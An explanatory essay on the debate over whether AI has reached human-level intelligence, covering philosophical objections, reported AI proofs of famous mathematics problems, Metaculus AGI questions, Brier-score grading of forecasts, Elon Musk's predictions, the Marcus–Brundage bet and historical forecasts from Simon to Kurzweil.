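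Some critics say that models only interpolate, meaning they fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. One commenter at Leiter Reports thought there were strong theoretical reasons to believe this, but added that most human work, including science, is also interpolation. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply to data as complicated as language, where almost any new input counts as outside the examples.

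### Performance and what lies behind it

Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is a longer version of a reply he published in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. The three argue that Chen and colleagues confuse performance on tasks with intelligence, since very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

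The pigeon example is a better argument for running more tests than for distrusting tests, because the way to find out that a pigeon's ability is narrow is to give it other tasks. Marcus and his co-authors take this approach themselves when they cite a comparison of how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. Marcus and his co-authors also say that models become unstable when a situation changes slightly, and that they depend on people to set up and correct their work. These are claims about behaviour, so they address Chen and colleagues' argument directly, and newer models could prove them wrong.

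They also complain that some researchers have weakened the meaning of AGI from the original standard of robust, flexible competence in many environments to high benchmark scores. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original standard. That definition supports their point about breadth, because a model that does well only on familiar tests would score poorly. But it doesn't support their point about inner processes, because its formula adds up rewards regardless of how the agent obtained them, so even a gigantic look-up table could get close to the maximum score.

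In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against Chen and colleagues that a large enough look-up table of prepared answers could handle any typed conversation, but only the people who programmed it would be intelligent. He agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but says that a good inference uses everything we know. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully if she knows that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and went to school, and that neither is true of a language model.

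This seems to be the strongest reply, because it explains why the same performance can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine. A person with an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, while GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. But this difference is only a reason to want evidence from more kinds of task. Maudlin goes further, saying that no output, however good, would be enough by itself. The table supports this claim as a point of logic, but is much less convincing as an explanation of what real models do. Whoever fills in the table must already have the answers, and no programmer could have entered the answer to a problem that nobody had solved before the machine did.

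### Replies that reject the premise

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, so there is no rival explanation for intelligent human behaviour. But engineers designed language models, and Vannacci argues that their known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word), is enough to explain what they do. Vannacci concludes that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

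It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, because a machine that works as designed always has a mechanical explanation. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, people would no longer meet it either. The explanation that a model "predicts tokens" is also incomplete. It describes what developers trained the model to do, but not how the model finds a particular proof. Similarly, natural selection explains why people have brains, but not how they solve crosswords. Vannacci grants that it is difficult to retrace the steps behind a model's output.

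*No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) makes a more thorough philosophical case. Feser says that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just tasks that require intelligence, though this is easy to fix by listing the tasks. He also says that it is too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, because an imitation of intelligence would meet it. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning, so they only simulate intelligence, however well they do it. He compares AI to stage magicians, whose methods we know are tricks no matter how impressive the show is.

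The comparison fails for tasks whose results can be checked. A magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, but a machine that "simulates" proving a theorem may produce a valid proof. Feser could reply that the proof is real but the machine doesn't understand it. One of his readers asks whether there is anything a computer will never be able to do because it lacks real intelligence. If there isn't, his objection matters for what machines are, and perhaps for how we should treat them, but not for whether they outperform people.

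Feser and Vannacci therefore reject the premise that behaviour could establish a machine's intelligence, whereas Marcus and his co-authors partly accept it but dispute the results. The question in *Nature*'s headline is unhelpful because it implies that "human-level intelligence" is one thing. *Turing cycles*, a short philosophical reply, describes it as a tangle of related abilities and suggests that present systems have reached it in one sense but not in another.

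### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much the answer depends on the definition of AGI. The paper sorts definitions into families by what each counts as an achievement, then applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
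|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Place in a classification of capabilities | Not certified |
| Profile on psychological tests | Not certified |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not certified |
| Replacement of human workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because this view refuses to name a unit | No yes-or-no answer |

The claim that a system matches "a well-educated adult" on "many" tasks is weaker than it sounds. The phrase "a well-educated adult" comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score, which requires a system to match such a person across ten broad abilities. Chen and colleagues' standard of "almost all" is also more demanding than "many", so the one positive verdict in the table doesn't automatically apply to their argument.

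The verdicts are one person's judgement. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them and did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and says others still need to repeat the exercise. Some verdicts may already be out of date. Aguilera Briones cites a best score of 24% on Chollet's puzzles in a 2025 competition, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored much higher on a newer set.

Aguilera Briones also doubts that everyone once agreed on the standard, since a survey two decades ago had already collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Whoever defines AGI also determines when a company can announce it, which can affect the company's value and trigger regulation. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a company profits from the conclusion its definition supports, though a definition isn't wrong just because a company wrote it.

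### Research mathematics and the superhuman tier

Mathematics provides some of the clearest evidence about the superhuman tier, because it has famous problems that the best mathematicians have failed to solve. When Marcus and his co-authors wrote their reply, the main examples were language models' correct proofs for some of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that these successes came mostly from quickly searching and recombining known techniques. They add that some of Erdős's problems are unsolved because they are obscure rather than deep.

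On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem, so obscurity can't explain this result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down. The problem carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such motion can break down, and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Altman later described this result in Abu Dhabi. The 10,000 agents needed 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described it as by far the most important proof an AI had found, if it survived further scrutiny.

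That scrutiny has revealed a problem, though probably not a fatal one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that the two don't match. The computer's check of the code therefore doesn't verify the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

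The source of the proof's ideas is also in dispute. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic with a collaborator at Anthropic raised the possibility that OpenAI's model had used his unpublished ideas. OpenAI denies this. If he is right, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, is more useful for a comparison with one person. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so if each group stands for one problem, it produced something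 OpenAI considered worth releasing for roughly one in 11. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose details such as the prompts and the computing used.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who produced one October result, related to the Riemann hypothesis, would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that only about a third of the results came with formal proofs. People have to find the time to check the rest.

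OpenAI's next major claim, announced on 26 October, was a formal proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, exists as rigorous mathematics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked it. They explain that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether the theorem it proves is the one announced. OpenAI's theorem was at first slightly too weak. The five physicists wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. They also found that it didn't properly credit earlier work.

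Experts disagree about how much this achieves. The prize problem also requires a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI's proof doesn't address this. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, argues that the official rules exclude this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, and that OpenAI therefore hasn't solved even half of the problem. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but notes that it builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

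In Bostrom's terms, Witten's remark suggests an advantage that is collective rather than one of quality, since more people of the same ability could have done the work. Witten knows of no comparable earlier work on the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a machine found one soon, that would be better evidence of original thinking than the existence proof is.

Alpöge worked with Claude for six weeks on the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof can't show what a machine does alone. Not Boring's newsletter *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz describing the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper, so mathematicians can be confident that the hypothesis is true without yet understanding why.

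If even a few of these results hold up, machines have reached the superhuman tier in mathematics, at least when people choose the problems. But a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't show that a model can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Chen and colleagues still need evidence about the ordinary tasks on which models have done badly.

### Moving the goalposts

People who doubt such achievements are often accused of moving the goalposts. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a recurring pattern in AI research, now called the AI effect, in which people stop treating the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics said it had used brute force instead of understanding. Vannacci's argument follows the same pattern, because it treats a known mechanism as an alternative to intelligence.

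Critics can reasonably change the standard after learning that a machine can pass a test without general intelligence. People took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence because it seemed to require abilities that are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else, so winning at chess stopped being good evidence of general intelligence in machines. It is less reasonable to drop a test without saying what the machine still lacks, or to announce a harder one only after each success.

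Marcus and his co-authors make the opposite accusation, that enthusiasts have made the standard easier to meet. Both sides can guard against the charge of shifting standards by stating in advance what would change their minds. Chen and colleagues partly did this when they described the superhuman tier seven months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. The charge doesn't apply to Feser, because his standard never depended on performance, but this also means that a machine's performance can neither support nor refute his view.

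### Individuals and the collective

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that when AI outperforms individual people, this proves less than it seems to, because human intelligence is mainly collective. Scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and a language developed over many generations. Groups whose members have different perspectives and communicate well can outperform even their best members. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger write that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate.

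The objection that a machine can beat every individual and still fall short of humanity is correct. But a comparison with individuals still includes the collective's contribution. A mathematician who competes with a model has, like the model, learned from centuries of other people's work, so beating her means beating someone with that help. The objection is strong against the claim that a machine is smarter than humanity, but much weaker against the claim that it is smarter than any one person.

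Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's statement that AI systems don't cooperate was already doubtful by September, when Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The translation runs to about 13 million lines of code, and Quanta Magazine reports that experts were satisfied with it. Agents can't produce a proof of that size without dividing the work and making the parts fit together. This doesn't show that they form social bonds or share moral reasoning, which Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also mention, but a group can do a lot of mathematics without either.

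Their argument about diversity is stronger. About 80% of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000, so models learn from a narrow part of human experience. Running more copies of a model doesn't make up for this, because all the copies learned from the same data.

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many mathematicians years to prove. The proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no individual had ever fully understood it. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the whole proof into the proof-checking language Lean and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. The AI had checked more of the proof than any one person could, but people had worked out that proof together.

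## How a forecast of machine intelligence is checked

People who disagree about whether machines have reached human-level intelligence will also disagree about whether a forecast of it came true, unless the forecaster explained in advance how the forecast would be judged.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Checking a forecast requires an event, a date, a probability and resolution criteria (the stated rule for deciding whether the event happened). For example, a weather forecast of a 70% chance of at least a millimetre of rain at Heathrow tomorrow includes all four.

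The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its October 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this prediction has no definition of AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could mark it a year later. The omission is odd because the report marks its own predictions fairly strictly. It judged two of the previous year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong, and when a prediction had several conditions, it counted all of them. Lee contrasts this with the forecasting panel LEAP, which defines AGI as AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person would cost. That is still hard to measure, but people who disagree about whether AI has reached it are at least using the same definition.

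Setting the criteria after a forecast is made can change the claim being tested. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions, including one that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2016. He said that within five years deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training them. The site counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether programs had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

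### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and similarly for her other probabilities. The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the forecaster's probability for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

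Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If she believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 90% instead, it rises to 0.25.

Calibration alone doesn't show how good a forecaster is. Suppose five out of ten events happened. Ana gave each of them a 50% chance. Ben gave 80% to five events, four of which happened, and 20% to the other five, one of which happened. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's Brier score is 0.16 and Ana's is 0.25, where lower is better, because Ben could partly tell which events would happen.

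One missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a wide range. In August 2025, the forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) collectively gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Newspapers usually report the middle date. If no such system has been devised by then, the forecast for that date gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), the same as a 50% forecast for a coin toss. A person who had given 90% for that date would score 0.81. Even that wouldn't be enough to show that the person forecasts badly, since a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts fail one time in ten.

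### Two questions on Metaculus

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first "general" one will. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the "weakly general" question, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* contains a March 2026 copy of the "general" one.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
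|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask it |
| Knowledge | 90% on sentences where common sense decides what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average across a large set of exam questions in many subjects |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
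| Practical skill | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |
| Who can do each task | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

Both questions require a single unified system, which for the easier question means, for example, that the system can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Under the early text, a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough, and the question's author and two AI experts of his choice would vote on any dispute.

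The community's median dates have moved a good deal.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The first date for general AI comes from Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Both October dates come from the page of Anthony (2020), the user who wrote the easier question, and the July dates come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, records an even earlier median for weakly general AI, 18 October 2025.

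Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI became 16 months later. AI improved quickly during that time, so the forecasters had probably come to doubt that anyone would soon complete these particular tests, rather than become more pessimistic about AI in general. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, claimed that only the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, remained by February 2026. AI companies have little reason to teach a chatbot to play a video game from 1984. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had instead picked the Turing test as the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one with an opponent.

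The more common complaint is that a system could meet the criteria without being what people mean by general AI. A developer could train one network on only the four tasks in the easier question, and it might be useless at a fifth task. The harder question may have the same flaw. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small market, gave a 76% chance that its author wouldn't consider the system that settles the Metaculus question to be AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes gaming of resolution criteria as a constant problem on prediction markets and Metaculus.

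Although precise criteria can fail to test what a forecast is about, looser ones leave the verdict to people who may profit from it. Manifold's market on weak AGI would resolve to "yes" if "industry experts" agreed that it had arrived, and one user refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased.

### Elon Musk's forecasts

Musk has made this kind of forecast for more than a decade. Fortune (2022) reports that in 2014 he predicted "something dangerous" would happen with AI in five to ten years. That forecast is too vague to check, but his later ones are more specific.

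| Date of forecast | What AI would be | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Vastly smarter than humans | Mid-2025 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Better than people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

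The 2020 forecast comes from an interview with *The New York Times*. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) responded to the 2022 forecast in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Marcus quotes the 2024 forecast in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* as "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year".

According to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026), Musk said at Davos in January 2026 only that "we might have" such an AI by the end of the year, but he was firmer about the following year. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) says that the August forecast excluded anything that requires "shaping atoms". In September, Chollet reposted his 2021 forecast that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk replied that this was too conservative,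 according to the Russian translation of his reply in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026).

Musk's deadline moved 24 months later in the 29 months from April 2024 to August 2026, so the time left shrank only from about 21 months to 16. His forecast date for AI to surpass all of humanity didn't get any closer. Gizmodo quotes him in April 2024 as saying that this was "probably five years away", and RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»* reports that he again said about five years in July 2026. In the same article, the security consultant Alexey Lukatsky objects that nobody has learned to calculate humanity's combined intelligence.

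The forecasts describe different events, although these calculations treat them as the same one. The 2024 forecast compares AI with one person at a time. The August 2026 forecast is easier to fulfil because it leaves out physical tasks, but much harder because it requires superhuman performance at every digital task. The deadlines also haven't always moved later. In 2022 Musk expected AGI by 2029, and two years later he gave a much earlier date for something at least as impressive.

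On 4 December 2026, the end-of-2026 deadline had not yet passed. If it passes without such an AI, the miss shouldn't count heavily against Musk, because he said only "might". If that meant a 40% chance, for example, his squared error would be 0.16. "No later than next year" is a much stronger claim, and nobody can mark it as wrong before the end of 2027. In November, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, but this doesn't settle the matter because he didn't say which of his forecasts it fulfilled.

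### Did the 2025 forecast fail?

Whether the April 2024 forecast came true depends on what "smarter than any one human" means.

| Meaning | Had it happened by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|
| Smarter than one named person | Yes for many people, at least on written tests |
| Smarter than the median adult | Yes in knowledge and written reasoning, no in lasting memory |
| Smarter than every individual, each taken as a whole | Depends on the tasks and weights |
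| Smarter than the composite expert | No |
| Smarter than humanity acting together | No, but Musk had given a later date for this |

The middle row is the most natural reading of Musk's words and the hardest to judge. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 71% of its comparisons with professionals in 44 occupations. An experienced nurse might match the nurses but would do badly against most of the lawyers and engineers, so probably no single person could reach 71% overall. Musk was arguably right on those tasks by that measure, but he would be wrong if they also included driving or learning a job over several months.

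Most people who heard the forecast probably expected something stronger, an AI that nobody could outdo at hard thinking. In 2025 it was still easy to find people who could, including the contestants who outscored the best AI systems at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Forecast Ledger's verdict of "Missed" therefore seems fair, though Musk is partly to blame for leaving the question open. Researchers raised the problem at the time. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*, the computer scientist Blake Richards says there is no general test of being smart because there is no widely accepted definition. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggests one possible criterion, that the AI must do better than people at completely new problems, where it has no data from people solving something similar.

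In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus writes that the forecast "didn't come true" and that Musk has since "quietly" pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus is right about the dates but ignores the change in the forecast's wording. He also argues that machines still make things up and that the smartest people can write prize-winning novels. The point about novels matters only if AI has to beat every person at their own speciality, which is the composite standard.

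Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million after the April 2024 forecast, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million bet after the August 2026 forecast. Musk responded to neither offer. His silence shows little about his confidence, since $1 million is a trivial sum to him, but a bet would have forced the two men to agree on criteria for deciding who won.

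The best defence of forecasts like Musk's is that most people erred further in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else expected progress to be too slow. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a forecast that Marcus himself dismissed as "pure fantasy" but that Todd credits with anticipating AI's progress in mathematics. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Stretching the 21 months in Musk's April 2024 forecast in the same way gives a range from the end of 2025 to mid-2029.

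This defence is partly reasonable. If AI surpasses every individual in 2028, Musk will have been three years out, while someone who said 2050 will have been 22 years out. But a person who always says "next year" will eventually be right too. Suppose the event happens in the tenth year. Someone who gives it a 90% chance every year has a Brier score of 0.73, while someone who gives it 10% every year scores 0.09, where lower is better. The second person scores better because they were much closer in the first nine years, even though they missed the tenth.

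### Listing the tasks in advance

Marcus did find someone to bet with. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, include four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two at expert level and four that only the most capable people can do:

- follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters, do the same for a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours;
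- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. A task counts as possible if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify, but some tailoring is allowed. This rule addresses part of the complaint about Metaculus's criteria.

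If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charity, and the money is weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than it looks. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance. The squared error of a 91% forecast will be 0.83 if he loses and 0.01 if he wins, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for the Metaculus forecast.

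The criteria needed revision despite the care taken in writing them. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the proof task, which originally covered any proof in the literature. In the revised version, the AI must translate proofs from 20 papers in different areas, all building on results already in a computer library, and get all 20 right.

In September 2026, Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. The announcement of the bet describes Brundage as strongly confident, and several results since Marcus's verdict have strengthened Brundage's case. AI systems have translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, so the proof task looks close to done, if it isn't already. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games are some evidence that AI can do the video game task, though those games are much simpler than most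 commercial ones. The judges would also have to decide whether solving a famous mathematical problem counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, and how much human involvement to allow.

Brundage wins the bet only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery even if it does everything else on the list. Hardly anyone alive could do eight of the ten. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI had become smarter overall than every individual human.

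## Forecasts by individuals and small teams, compared with events

People have predicted dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, long before Musk did. Enough of those dates have passed to see which kinds of reasoning have worked.

### The early optimists

In 1955, four researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected significant progress within the summer, but most of it took decades. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that this forecast would still have seemed the most reliable at the time. The proposers had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and computers could already do mathematics that only very skilled people had managed.

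Herbert Simon, who took part in the workshop and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made four predictions in 1957 for the following ten years. He and his colleague Allen Newell published them in 1958.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
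| A computer will write music that critics consider aesthetically valuable | Hard to judge, since critics disagree |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | No |

Simon and Newell had recently helped write a program that proved 38 theorems from a famous book on logic. They believed it solved problems much as people do, and that similar programs would soon handle harder ones. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that machines would be capable, within 20 years, "of doing any work a man can do". This forecast was clearly wrong, since in 1985 no machine could clean a kitchen or hold an ordinary conversation.

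I. J. Good made a more cautious forecast in his 1965 paper, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did. If he meant a probability of 60%, his squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.90 for a forecast of 95%.

In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. This is the most quoted forecast of the period, but Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. In his 1967 book, a safer source, he wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast had failed by 1997 at the latest, though it was much closer than the one in the magazine.

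These men mostly assumed that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. Since computers could already prove theorems, understanding a children's story seemed a small step. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody had yet noticed Moravec's paradox, which is that computers need relatively little computation for abstract reasoning but an enormous amount for seeing and moving, which people do without effort.

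### From faster computers to human-level ability

Later forecasters tried to use a calculation instead of impressions of how difficult the problem was. They estimated how much computing a brain does, then extended the trend in computer speed to predict when a machine would match it.

In a 1998 paper, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain from that of the retina. He reckoned that the retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which makes $10^9$ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got $10^{14}$. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was close, since a graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 could do roughly $8 \times 10^{13}$ calculations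 per second.

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in 2019. In 2019, a graphics card at about that price did around $10^{13}$ calculations per second at ordinary precision, less than a thousandth of his figure. Kurzweil allowed another decade for the software and predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 1990 he had predicted that this would happen between 2020 and 2070.

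The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also relied largely on the hardware trend. In 1993 he wrote that within 30 years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". Enthusiasts had already been promising AI in 30 years for the past 30 years, so he added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 2023, when that period ended, language models could beat most people on many written tests but still failed at many things people find easy. Vinge could have answered that the means to create superhuman intelligence existed even if nobody had created it yet, so the 2030 date, which refers to its actual creation, is a better test.

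The main strength of such forecasts is that large differences between estimates for the brain change the predicted date relatively little. Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's, but if computers double in speed every 18 months, that delays the result by only about 11 years.

The step from computing power to ability is weaker, because a computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program. Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain does about $10^{13}$ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer passed that figure in 2002, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. His answer was that researchers need cheap machines to experiment on, not one supercomputer that other scientists are using. That seems largely right, because the methods behind language models began to work well only once researchers had a lot of computing power to try them with.

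The calculation also leaves out the computing needed for learning. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations. A machine that did $10^{14}$ per second, Moravec's figure for a human brain, would take more than 6,000 years to do that many. A forecast could therefore be exactly right about when a cheap computer would match the brain's speed and still be wrong by decades about when anyone could afford to train it.

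Kurzweil also claimed that a general "law of accelerating returns" governs biological evolution as well as technology. Armstrong and colleagues test such laws by asking whether they would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. They reject the general law because meteors could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed the Renaissance. They trust Kurzweil's argument about computing more, because they find it much harder to imagine an industrial civilisation over the past 50 years without rapid growth in computing.

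### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 for 2009 and judged 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

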